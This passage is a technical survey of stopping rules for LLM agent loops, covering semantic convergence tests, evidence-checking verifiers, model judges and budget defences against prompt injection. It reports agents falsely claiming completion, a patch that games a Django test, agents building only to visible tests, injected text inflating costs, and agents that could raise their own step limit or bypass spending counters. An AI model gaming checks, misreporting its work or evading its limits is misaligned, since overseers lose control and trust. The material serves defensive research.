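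Asking the model whether to stop worked no better. When its tests first passed, Qwen3.6-27B chose to submit in only 6–7% of 439 cases, although its patch was already correct in 61–72% of the cases where it chose to continue. Training it on its own runs, cut off at the second pass, made it stop earlier. Over six training runs, this saved 30% on average and lost 1.2 points, again without establishing non-inferiority. But this is learned termination, because the trained model determines when to stop instead of a fixed rule.

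### Comparing drafts by meaning

A loop that writes text usually has no tests to run. Sahil Shrivastava's *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* studies a loop in which a Writer model drafts an answer to a question, a Critic model comments on the draft, and the Writer revises it.

An embedding model turns each draft into a list of 384 numbers, eₜ, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between a draft and the previous one is

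dₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁)

where the cosine measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The distance is 0 if they point in exactly the same direction, and it can't exceed 2.

From the second draft on, the program makes these checks in order and stops at the first that succeeds:

1. The Critic has approved the draft.
2. The last two distances are both below 0.06.
3. A judge model's quality score has not risen since the previous draft.
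4. The loop has reached its maximum number of rounds, here six.

Requiring two small distances in a row gives the loop a **patience window**, so one minor revision does not end it. Only the fourth check guarantees that the loop ends.

Shrivastava traces the loop on the question "Are both cypress and ajuga genera?", to which the correct answer is no:

| Round | Words | Distance | Quality score | Decision |
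|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | none yet | 0.54 | Continue |
| 2 | 82 | 0.144 | 0.62 | Continue |
| 3 | 110 | 0.027 | 0.64 | Continue, after one small change |
| 4 | 162 | 0.007 | 0.62 | Stop, after two small changes |

The test saved two of the six rounds. By the time it stopped the run, the answer to a yes-or-no question was ten times as long as the first draft and scored slightly lower than the third. The distances show only that the drafts had settled. A Writer that kept answering "yes", whether or not that was correct, could have produced the same numbers.

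### Sixty questions

Shrivastava then tested the loop on 60 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. The loop ran for six rounds on each question, and every stopping rule then worked on the same recorded drafts. Changes in quality are relative to an average score of 0.670, on a scale from 0 to 1, after six rounds:

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Change in tokens | Change in quality |
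|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's approval, or six rounds | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Distance, or six rounds | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| All four checks | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |

The distance test used 38% fewer tokens with no detectable loss of quality. However, the judge's scores varied too much to rule out a drop of more than 0.02, so the test was not shown to be non-inferior. The Critic never ended a run early. Using all four checks cut rounds the most among the adaptive rules but more than doubled the tokens, because the program had to call the judge after every draft.

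A fixed limit of three rounds used less compute than the distance test and scored about the same. The test needs two distances, and the first is available only in round 2, so it can never stop a run before round 3. The test would therefore have to produce better answers than the fixed limit to justify the extra compute.

A single draft scored higher than six rounds. The difference may be due to chance, but the single draft met the standard for non-inferiority. Similarly, *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that models' gains from repeated self-revision on a question-answering test levelled off after the first pass.

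Choosing the best-scoring draft for each question in hindsight would have raised the average score by 0.115. Shrivastava concludes that finding the best round is the real unsolved problem. But some of that 0.115 may come from random errors in the judge's scores. If all six drafts were equally good and the errors had a standard deviation of 0.09, the highest of the six scores would still be about 0.11 above the average.

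The experiment also used the same 8-billion-parameter model as the Writer, the Critic and the judge, and HotpotQA answers are short and often need only one draft. A long report written by a stronger model might gain much more from revision.

### The withdrawn guarantee

In an earlier version of the project, Shrivastava claimed that the loop was certain to converge because each revision was a contraction. A contraction is an operation that shrinks the distance between any two inputs to at most a fixed fraction c of its previous size, where c is below 1. If c were 1/2 and the first distance were 0.16, the next three could be at most 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02, so the distance test would have to fire by the fifth draft. Under suitable conditions, Banach's fixed-point theorem also guarantees that repeating a contraction leads to the same end point from any start.

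Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has proved that a language model's revisions contract. The theorem also applies only to operations that always give the same result for the same input, and a model can revise the same draft differently each time. Tacheny (2025) argues more broadly, in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, that researchers cannot verify that a model's prompted changes to text meet the conditions of classical stability theorems.

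On the 60 questions, the distances fell on average from round to round, but they fell at every round in only about 5% of the sequences. This tendency was measured over past runs and does not guarantee that the next run will behave the same way. Even a proof of contraction would have guaranteed only that the drafts settle, possibly on a wrong answer.

Whether a loop settles also depends on its instructions. Tacheny gave an 8-billion-parameter model the same sentence about music under two prompts and ran each loop for 50 rounds. When the prompt asked for a more fluent sentence with the same meaning, the text settled into a narrow range, with a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95 between successive versions. When it asked the model to summarise the sentence and negate its main idea, similarity mostly fluctuated between 0.2 and 0.6 and no stable pattern emerged. A convergence test would probably not have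 ended the second loop, and with a similarity threshold of 0.96 it might not have ended the first. The paper presents only one sequence per prompt, so it doesn't show how often either outcome occurs.

### Stable but wrong, or alternating

Text can stay much the same while its correctness changes. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had four models try to improve their own answers over 12 turns. Code changed little in meaning from turn to turn, yet it often stopped working. With one of the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 90% of the tasks at the first turn, but the stronger models' pass rates often fell close to zero by the fourth. The models saw only their previous answer, not the original task, which probably made the decline worse.

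In mathematics, the risk was the opposite, stopping too early. Solutions tended to stay the same at first, but asking for more detail on each step sometimes led to a correct answer late in the run. With that prompt, Llama-3.1-8B ended with about 82% of its answers correct, as graded by a model. A rule that ended the run as soon as the solution seemed to stop changing could have missed much of this improvement.

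Drafts can also alternate between two wordings. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase their own output 15 times in a row. Each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier instead of introducing new wording. The same thing happened when the models repeatedly polished a text or translated it back and forth.

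A distance test can fail in two ways when a Writer alternates between two answers. If the answers are very different, the distance stays large and the test never stops the loop, even though nothing new is appearing. If they differ only by a "yes" or a "no" in 160 words, the distance may be small enough to stop the loop, and the answer the user gets then depends on which round it stopped in. Comparing each draft with the one two rounds back would catch the first problem but miss a cycle of three drafts.

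A **stagnation test** checks for repetition in what an agent does. OpenHands has one on by default, which detects patterns such as the same action producing the same result four times, an action leading to an error three times, and two action-result pairs alternating for six cycles.

Such a test can stop an agent that is repeating an action for good reason, such as checking whether a long job has finished. It can also miss an agent that is stuck. The OpenHands detector compares the model's stated reasoning as well as its action, so an agent that rewords its reasoning each time could run the same useless command indefinitely without triggering the repetition check. The agent therefore still needs a step limit.

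## Can an independent check decide that a task is complete?

A program can treat the agent's "done" as a proposal and let separate code, a verifier, accept or refuse it. This works if someone can state beforehand what the finished task must satisfy and the code can see the evidence. In outline:

```
feedback = none
for attempt in range(5):
    proposal = run_agent(task, feedback, max_steps=20)
    accepted, feedback = verify(requirements, tool_log, proposal)
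    if accepted:
        return "complete"
return "exhausted"
```

The agent still chooses when to propose stopping, but its message alone can't end the run as "complete". *When May an Agent Stop?* (Jason Liu, 2026) tests a strict version called **Evidence-Carrying Termination** (ECT), in which the agent must attach evidence to every required claim in its answer.

### One lookup, claim by claim

Suppose a user asks an agent how much sales at a shop in Leeds rose from March to April. Under ECT, the run goes like this:

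1. **Requirements.** Before the run, someone other than the agent writes down what the answer needs. Here it has one slot, `change`, which must rest on the Leeds sales figures for March and April. The only permitted calculation is April minus March.
2. **Log.** The agent queries the sales database twice. A trusted program, the adapter, records each result as a receipt. Receipt r1 shows a successful query that returned 41,200 for Leeds in March, and r2 shows 44,700 for April.
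3. **Certificate.** To propose stopping, the agent submits the claim (`change`, 3,500, [r1, r2], difference). It adds digests of the task description and the log. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes if the underlying data changes.
4. **Verification.** Ordinary code compares the digests, confirms that the slot has a value, and looks up both receipts. It checks that both queries succeeded and that they cover the right shop and months. It then repeats the calculation, gets 3,500, and returns COMPLETE.

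If any check fails, the verifier returns CONTINUE with codes that identify the problem. An internal error in the verifier also produces CONTINUE. These mistakes would all lead to a refusal:

| Mistake | Check that catches it |
|---|---|
| The agent reports that it is done but fills no slot | Required slots |
| r1 holds the March figure for York | Scope |
| The request for r2 went through, but the reply contained a database error | Validity of the receipt |
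| The claim cites r9, which is not in the log | Existence of the receipt |
| The agent writes 5,300 instead of 3,500 | Repeated calculation |

The verifier can repeat only calculations from a fixed list, such as sums, differences, ratios and rankings, so it cannot check a claim that sales rose because of a new window display.

### What acceptance proves

Liu's guarantee is one of **relative soundness**, which depends on two assumptions. The requirements must state everything that completion should involve, and the adapter must record the tool results faithfully. If both hold and the verifier returns COMPLETE, every required slot has a value, every cited receipt is valid and in scope, and the permitted calculation reproduces each claimed value within the stated tolerance. The proof is short because the code can reach its last line, `return complete`, only by passing every check.

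ECT certifies that the log supports the answer, not that the answer is true. If the user wanted sales after refunds and the requirements don't mention refunds, the verifier accepts the wrong number. It also accepts a wrong number if the adapter records York's sales under Leeds. Even when the requirements and the adapter are correct, it accepts a wrong number if the database itself is wrong.

This is still a completion guarantee, which a "done" message alone can't provide.

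### Refusing forever

ECT's verifier doesn't guarantee that the agent will terminate. If the database goes offline after the first query, the agent can't obtain r2, and the verifier will reject every honest certificate. The same happens if the shop was closed in April and the requirements call for a number. Liu therefore includes an operation for reporting that the data are missing, but whoever writes the requirements has to allow it.

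The loop needs a structural limit and should also have a way to record that the agent is stuck. Liu leaves it to the surrounding program to decide whether the agent is stuck, because a refusal shows only that the current certificate is inadequate, and the agent may still be able to repair it.

Other designs also separate the two decisions. In *openJiuwen* (2026), a framework for coding agents, an evaluator returns "continue", "complete" or "blocked", and the run stops at

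T = the first t at which the evaluator returns something other than "continue", or a hard limit is reached

Without the hard limit, T could be infinite. *Bounded Loops* describes a test of the same separation in which the agent always claims completion and the check always refuses. The run must end as HALT, not DONE. *Prime Agent* (2026) has a mode that runs a task-specific test after every turn, under limits on turns, tokens and time. In its other main mode, the agent itself marks the goal complete.

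Like any tool call, the check needs its own time-out. A check that could not run must not count as a pass. On GitHub, a required check that reports "skipped" or "neutral" satisfies the requirement, so *Agentic process evidence* (2026) recommends that a check on an agent's evidence report failure instead.

### How ECT performed

Liu first tested ECT on frozen moments from synthetic tasks, such as lookups, totals and comparisons over time. From each of 36 tasks, Liu made one version with sound evidence and eight with a deliberate fault, for a total of 288 faulty versions. Each stopping rule then decided whether the agent could stop:

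| Stopping rule | Faulty versions accepted, of 288 | Sound versions not accepted, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's completion signal | 252 | 0 |
| Critic core from an existing agent program | 252 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the full trace | 56 | 18 |
| Comparison with the correct answer | 144 | 0 |
| ECT | 0 | 0 |

The comparison with the critic core is less impressive than it looks because the critic core never called a model on these versions. Hard-coded shortcuts made every decision, and they accepted seven of the eight faults on every task. Gemini was a stronger baseline, though it was an old model by late 2026. It accepted 19% of the faulty versions and failed to accept half of the sound ones.

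The rule with access to the correct answers accepted 144 faulty versions, presumably because their answers were right and only the evidence was wrong. So a "faulty" completion in this test did not always give the user a wrong answer.

Liu then tested each stopping rule with live agents on 22 new tasks. The agents ran each task three times from a point where the evidence was sufficient and three times from a point where it was not. That gave 132 runs per rule, 66 of which still needed work. Each run allowed at most four decisions and three further tool calls.

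| Stopping rule | Premature stops, of 66 | Supported completions, of 132 |
|---|---|---|
| Critic core | 47 | 84 |
| Critic core with its usual controller | 40 | 92 |
| Model reading the full trace | 18 | 64 |
| ECT | 0 | 97 |

ECT and the controller each completed all 66 runs that began with enough evidence. Of the other 66, the controller completed 26 and stopped 40 too early, while ECT completed 31 and left 35 unfinished. ECT therefore mainly turned false completions into unfinished runs, which a developer can at least recognise. Five more completions are too few to show that ECT finishes more work, but the result rules out a loss of more than 10 percentage points, the margin Liu set.

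Per run, ECT used about 4,650 more tokens than the controller, made 0.9 more decisions and cost about a quarter of a cent more. Over 132 runs, the extra cost was about $0.32, or less than a cent for each premature stop avoided.

The zeros are weak evidence. Liu wrote the requirements and built the adapter for tasks with known answers, so both assumptions mostly held by design, and relative soundness then predicts zero. Most of the faults also match particular checks in the verifier. Three kinds of fault that were new in the live test led to no premature stops in 18 runs, compared with 6 for the controller, but these faults also violated the stated requirements. The evidence comes from one author, and nobody has reported an independent replication. It is unknown how well ECT would work with requirements that a busy developer wrote for a real task.

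### When a model writes the requirements

Writing requirements for every task takes effort. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) gives that job to a model, which turns the user's goal into a sequence of stages before the work begins. Each stage has a gate, a command that must run and succeed. The program reports DONE only after every gate on the path has passed.

Deng proves that no run reports a false success if three assumptions hold: a gate passes only when its condition is true, no route to DONE avoids the gates, and the conditions together imply the goal. Ordinary code can enforce the second assumption. The third depends on the model's plan, and this is where the system failed in early tests. In one test, the goal was to create a file named `hello.py`, but the plan's gates checked `hellopy.py`. In another, the goal was a function that rejected five listed kinds of dangerous file path, but the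 plan reduced them to one gate that a single-line check could satisfy. The agent met the gates' conditions without cheating and reported success.

Deng then added an auditor that compares the plan with the wording of the goal before any work starts. In the main experiment, three systems each made 1,050 runs with the same tasks and models. Reflexion has an agent criticise its own attempts, and StateFlow uses stages but does not require executed gates:

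| System | Correct reports of success | False reports of success | Share of reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-Autopilot | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Reflexion | 92 | 85 | 52% |
| StateFlow | 293 | 263 | 53% |

(The paper's own table gives 85 correct reports for Goal-Autopilot, but its outcomes then add up to 1,055. Its percentages imply 80.)

Goal-Autopilot made few false reports largely because it rarely did any work. It stalled in 928 runs, and in 866 of them the auditor had rejected the plan before the agent took any action. On the 750 runs with real software bugs, it reported success five times, and all five reports were false. The overall false-report rate of 0.95% is therefore little help in deciding whether to believe a report of success on a hard task.

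*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) guards against a related problem, in which an agent narrows the goal to match the work it has done, for example by treating the goal as passing the tests it was given. Its method derives the acceptance criteria from the task description and information about the starting state, without access to the agent's work or report. This prevents the agent's result from influencing the criteria, but they may still be incomplete.

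### The agent's own tests

For coding agents, the most convenient check is a test the agent has written or chosen. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, had ten agents extend software features in stages and compared each agent's last test result with hidden tests of the requested behavior. The agent's last test passed in 73.8% of the stages. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 45.2% of the stages where the agent's last test failed. For Claude Opus 5.5, these hidden-test pass rates were 68.6% and 68.1%, so the result of its own test barely predicted whether its work would pass the hidden tests.

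An agent that misreads a requirement can put the same mistake into both the code and the test. Even where the agent's checks covered every stated criterion, only 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests. In 34 of a sample of 60 such failures, the code violated an explicit requirement in the specification. But the hidden tests were strict about names and interfaces, and about 18% of all failures happened because those tests would not compile with the agent's code.

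Failed tests did not stop the agents either. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failed test, the agent attributed the failure to an unrelated or existing problem. It had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 cases.

Tests written by someone else help, but they can also fail to check what was requested. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examines 184 failed attempts in which the agent's last test run passed and the agent then claimed success. In 93 of them, that run used the repository's own test suite.

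Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, traces how this happened with a bug in Django, a web framework. The request was to make an output object's `flush()` method send waiting text on at once. The official test does roughly this:

```
stdout.write('Working...')
stdout.flush()
stdout.write('OK')
assert underlying_flush.called
```

A patch by the model Qwen3-Coder left `flush()` useless but made every `write()` trigger a flush. The test passed because it checks only whether a flush occurred at some point. When Gao cleared the record just before the call to `flush()`, the patch failed. The patch also broke previously working programs whose output has no flush function.

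An agent that can see the tests may build only what they measure. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could use the tests passed them with a throwaway demo, while the library the user had requested was unused or missing. A check can even pass when there is no work to check. The condition "no test fails" holds for a project with no tests left, and *Bounded Loops* calls a gate vacuous if an empty result satisfies it.

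*Loop Engineering* (2026) accepts evidence only for the current version of the code, so a test that passed before the last edit no longer counts. It also treats a passing test, a successful deployment and a working service as evidence for different claims.

### A second model as judge

A second model can assess work that no fixed test covers, but it may rely on the agent's account of what happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, asked five models to judge from records of customer-service runs whether the agent had completed the task. The study scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of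 success.

Hiding the closing message helped only slightly, raising the best judge's score from 0.576 to 0.640. *NavHarness* (2026), a system for agents that navigate, withholds the agent's whole conversation from the judge and also lets the judge answer "unknown".

Advani's judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better. Advani also reports a best score of 0.54 on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps, which is little evidence of how good the judges are. All the AppWorld runs in that comparison had failed, and they differed only in whether the agent admitted it. A perfect judge would have marked every run as incomplete and scored 0.5.

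A small classifier trained on labelled customer-service runs scored 0.83. If reviewers checked the 10% of runs it found most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the flagged runs would be false alarms, so the classifier can help people decide what to review but can't replace the review.

Retries give a fallible judge more chances to accept a wrong answer. In Liu's static test, Gemini accepted 19.4% of faulty completions. If an agent submitted four wrong answers and the judge's errors were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.806⁴, or about 58%. Repeating a deterministic check on the same wrong answer does not create this risk.

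### Self-rated progress

The weakest check is the agent's own opinion of whether its work has improved. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, asked an agent to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator that the agent could not reach calculated the number of signups after each change. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but signups fell or stayed the same in 56% of them.

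Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. The figures are averages over three runs of six cycles, starting from 33.3 signups:

| Who or what decides | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model, reading the files and changes | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 0%, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

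The stronger model also rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. It could detect that a change made the page longer, but could not predict how visitors would react to the extra length.

On another task, the requirements were visible in the files: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge accepted no useless changes on this task, while half of the changes accepted on the agent's own word were useless. This suggests that a model judge can work well when it has direct access to the evidence. However, the study is a small pilot, and its simulated visitors followed a fixed formula. Signups on a real site vary from day to day, so a check would need many visitors to distinguish an improvement from chance.

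Measuring the outcome directly has a weakness too. When the agent removed the email verification step, the simulator counted more signups, but the judge rejected the change because the new accounts would be unverified. A business that cares about genuine customers would probably reject the change too.

### Which tasks allow requirements in advance

Requirements are easiest to write when the result leaves a record that code can inspect:

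| Task | What someone can require beforehand | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a figure | The source, the scope and the calculation | Whether the source is correct |
| Fixing a known bug | A test that fails now and must pass | Behavior that no test covers |
| Booking a trip | The dates, the passenger and a maximum price | Whether the traveller would have preferred another flight |
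| Writing a report | The length, the sections and a source for each claim | Whether the argument is sound |
| Increasing signups | A measure, a target and a waiting period | Harm that the measure does not count |
| Exploring a new research question | A budget and a format | What would count as an answer |

For tasks in the middle of the table, a developer can have code check what it can inspect and a person judge the rest. When the work has several parts, the final check should cover the whole request. *RegenHarness* (2026), a control program for robots, checks the original goal again after every part has passed. The FeatureArc results suggest why this is needed, since 69 of the 273 runs that passed the tests for the last stage failed the tests for the whole feature.

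For open-ended work, the completion criteria may be impossible to specify until the agent has found something. In that case, a verifier's "complete" means only that the report exists and cites its sources.

Even for suitable tasks, someone has to write the program's stopping rule separately for each one, as Wang and colleagues note in their study of progress reports. A general-purpose framework can't supply those rules in advance, which may be one reason many frameworks let signals from the model help decide when to stop.

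## Which guarantees survive hostile input?

A stopping guarantee survives hostile input only if it does not depend on anything an attacker can change. Agents read web pages, emails, documents and tool results that outsiders write. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in this material, and the model cannot reliably tell them from its developer's. The attacker may want to keep a run going, which wastes the developer's money, or to end it before the work is done.

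### When every run reaches the limit

A step limit survives hostile input because its proof holds for any model output. But an attacker can make every run reach the limit. If runs normally average 8 steps and the limit is 50, each request can take 6.25 times as many steps as usual.

The cost can rise much more, because the agent rereads its history at every step. With the figures from the earlier cost table (5,000 tokens at the start and 2,000 more per step), the totals are:

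| Run | Tokens read | Compared with an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run of 8 steps | 96,000 | 1 |
| Attacker prolongs it to 50 steps | 2,700,000 | 28 times |
| Attacker also fills the context window at every step | 10,000,000 | 104 times |

The last row assumes a window of 200,000 tokens and one model call per step. A cap on the length of replies and tool results would prevent the case in that row. A budget of 500,000 tokens would limit the run to about five times the ordinary number of tokens, whatever the attacker sends.

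A bound that comes from the task also survives if the attacker cannot change the size of the task. λ-RLM cuts a text into pieces without regard to its content, so only a longer text, not hostile wording, can prolong the cutting. In the earlier example, 128,000 tokens took 17 model calls, and a text 100 times as long would take 2,049. The developer also needs to limit the size of the input.

### Limits for each user and for the whole account

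A limit on each run does not restrict how many runs someone can start. At $0.02 per step, a run that reaches its 50-step limit costs $1. A user allowed 50 runs a day can cost the developer at most $50 a day, but an attacker with 1,000 free accounts can cost $50,000 a day. Only a limit on the developer's whole account caps the total cost.

The account limit creates its own risk, because the service stops for everyone when spending reaches the limit. With a limit of $3,000 a day, an attacker would need about 60 accounts to shut the service down, or just one if individual users had no limits.

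Limits on users work less well when the attacker plants text on a web page instead of using the service. The excess usage then comes from honest users' agents, so the limit locks out the victims. A separate cap on how much text any one outside source can add to a run would reduce the damage without blocking the user.

OWASP, a community project on software security, lists this kind of attack among the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Its entry *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* uses the term "denial of wallet" for an attack that exploits pay-per-use pricing to cause unsustainable costs. OWASP recommends input size limits, per-user quotas, time-outs, and limits on both queued and total actions. Unbounded consumption was tenth on the 2025 list and is sixth on the 2026 one, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

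These limits must end the run. *Token Amplification* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, cautions that a cap that only logs a warning measures the attack without stopping it.

### How much attacks have cost in tests

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested six models with tools that an attacker controlled. The models wrote 65 to 658 times as many tokens per question as usual, and most of their answers were still correct. With Llama-3.3-70B on one benchmark, the average rose from 260 tokens to 81,830, while the success rate fell only from 98.1% to 96.2%. Other jobs on the same hardware ran at about half their normal speed.

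Mistral Large's 658-fold increase, from 87 tokens to 57,255, is so high partly because its ordinary runs were so short. Seed-32B had the smallest increase, 65-fold, but wrote more under attack, going from 1,298 tokens to 85,037. The number of tokens written under attack is therefore a better guide than the ratio to how much an attack could make another agent write.

The same caution applies to *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which studies hostile tool results that stay in an agent's history and add to the cost of every later call. In one session, the model read 14,293 times as many tokens in total as in its first call, but even the ordinary 8-step run in the table above reads 19 times as many. The paper's prices are easier to interpret. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, 136 times as much as the most expensive ordinary one ($0.025).

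Attacks can also lengthen a single model call. *OverThink* (2025) examines slowdown attacks on reasoning models. When Zhou and colleagues adapted this attack to their own six models, output rose by a factor of 1.5 to 34. Providers bill hidden reasoning as output, so 10,000 extra tokens would cost $2.70 at the price *OverThink* gives for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is $270 per million output tokens. A step limit does not help, because all the extra text falls within one step. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) lists several ways to reduce such costs, including compression, adaptive stopping and training models to reason more concisely. Those three may lower the usual cost, but only a budget sets a maximum.

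The attacks are hard to detect when the agent still completes its task. Zhou and colleagues asked the models to monitor themselves and had two safety models review the full runs. These monitors flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs. Limits on tokens and tool calls capped usage, but the attacked runs tended to use as much of the allowance as they could. Developers should therefore set limits assuming that an attacker will use the full allowance.

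### Stop probabilities under attack

A stop rate estimated from ordinary runs guarantees nothing under attack, because an attacker who finds an input that keeps the agent running can use it every time.

The proof that a Transformer-based agent stops with probability 1 applies even when the context is hostile. But an attacker can steer the agent towards the contexts where stopping is least likely, and the proof fails if the attacker controls a tool and keeps it from returning.

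In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how far hostile text can postpone a model's decision to stop. They ran eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 60 questions that normally require several steps. Texts written in advance multiplied the number of steps by 2.33 on average, with averages for individual models ranging from 1.31 to 3.50. Texts adapted to the model and the question multiplied it by 3.57 on average, and by as much as 25.

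These multiples can greatly increase the number of runs that reach a limit. If an agent is equally likely to stop at every step and takes 8 steps on average, about 0.1% of its runs reach step 50. Multiplying the average length by 3.57 raises that share to about 17%, and multiplying it by 25 raises it to about 78%.

The attacker in Xu and colleagues' study could also try up to 20 rounds of attempts for each model and question, and at least doubled the number of steps in 86.3% of cases. A developer who tests ordinary runs doesn't search for the worst input in this way.

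Agents were generally more resistant on questions with checkable answers. One prewritten text multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on mathematics. The experiment used simulated tools and mostly models that are now old, so the exact multiples may not apply to current agents.

### A fixed total that retries cannot renew

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, tested a defence in which a trusted program outside the agent controls all spending:

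1. Before the run, the program divides the task into subtasks and fixes a total number of tokens. It holds back 10% of the total for recovery.
2. Each subtask receives one allowance. The agent cannot get another by retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask.
3. Before each model call, the program reserves the most that the call could use. Afterwards it returns whatever the call did not use.
4. The program marks a subtask as complete only after checking the business's own records, such as the status of an order. The agent's word is not enough.
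5. If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the program can resume it from a verified state. It can do this at most three times per run, using only the recovery reserve.

Token use cannot exceed the total if no call uses more than the program reserved for it. Every token in the total is either used, reserved for a call in progress, or still available. None of these amounts can be negative, and nothing adds to the total.

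Chen and colleagues compared this agent with one that had the same subtasks and step limit but no token budgets. They used 127 customer-service and similar tasks from τ²-bench. At the strongest level of each attack, Qwen3.8-Flash gave these results:

| Effect of the attack | Tokens per task without the defence | With the defence | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
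| A history that keeps growing | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| Repeated tool errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

Without an attack, both agents used about 180,000 tokens per task and succeeded 76% of the time, so the defence had almost no effect on token use or success rate. Under the first attack, the undefended agent used five times as many tokens, despite its limit of 100 steps.

Recovery accounted for much of the defended agent's success. Depending on the attack, the agent completed 55% to 64% of the attacked tasks with recovery on and 21% to 31% with it off. A defence that only stopped a run at the first sign of trouble would have left most of the tasks unfinished.

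With a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the defended agent completed fewer tasks than the undefended one under all three attacks at their strongest level. Both agents faced the same attacks. An attack designed specifically against this defence might reduce the defended agent's success rate further, but it could not make the agent exceed the token total while the proof's assumptions held.

### Runs that end too early

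Under the attack that kept enlarging the history, the undefended agent completed 57% of its tasks and the defended agent 43%. With the defense, the attacker wasted less money but prevented more work. Any fixed budget has this tradeoff, because the run ends when the budget runs out.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by releasing more money as the task progressed. Of 24 test workflows, 22 finished under this policy, compared with 13 under a fixed cap of $0.10. But an attacker who could fake the evidence of progress could unlock more spending, so such a policy still needs a fixed maximum.

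Hostile text might also lead the model itself to end a run too early. For example, an agent asked to check 40 files for security flaws might stop after three and report that it found none. The run is short and cheap, so neither a step limit nor a spending alarm would catch it. A verifier could detect the problem by requiring a record that the agent opened all 40 files, although the record would not show that it examined them properly. The experiments described here measured attacks that prolong runs or raise their cost, so they don't show how often an attack that ends a run early would succeed.

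A verifier's guarantee depends on correct requirements and an accurate log, so under attack it also depends on the attacker being unable to change either. In the earlier example of the shop in Leeds, an attacker who could edit the requirements could remove the need for the April figure, and one who could edit the log could insert a false figure. Securing both would still not protect against an attacker who altered the sales database itself.

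If a model derives its requirements from a bug report, whoever wrote the report can influence what counts as finished. A model that judges completion by reading the whole transcript also reads any hostile text in it.

An attacker who can only block access to the evidence cannot make a sound verifier accept unfinished work, but can make the run stop at its limit before the work is finished.

### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

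Every structural stopping condition depends on the agent being unable to alter the code that enforces it. This is easy to get wrong with a coding agent, which may run commands on the same machine as its own loop. If the step limit is in a file that the agent can edit, the agent can raise it. If the agent can read the model provider's API key, it can make calls that the program never counts. It might also start a new copy of itself with a fresh limit. Even an agent that isn't malicious might do any of these things to finish its task.

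Chen and colleagues keep the budgets, keys and completion checks in a separate service that every model and tool call must pass through. They assume that neither the agent nor the attacker can alter or bypass this service, but their experiments do not test that assumption.

In 2026, some agents acted outside the boundaries their developers intended, so the claim that an agent cannot alter its limits needs its own evidence. OWASP (2026) quotes Steve Wilson, who founded its list of risks, as recommending enforceable controls that assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled.

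A developer can test the separation by telling an agent, in an isolated copy of the system, to exceed its limits by any means. This test can reveal weaknesses but can't prove that there are none. In normal operation, the developer can also compare the provider's bill with the program's record of spending. If the bill is higher and pricing differences don't explain the gap, some calls have probably bypassed the counter.
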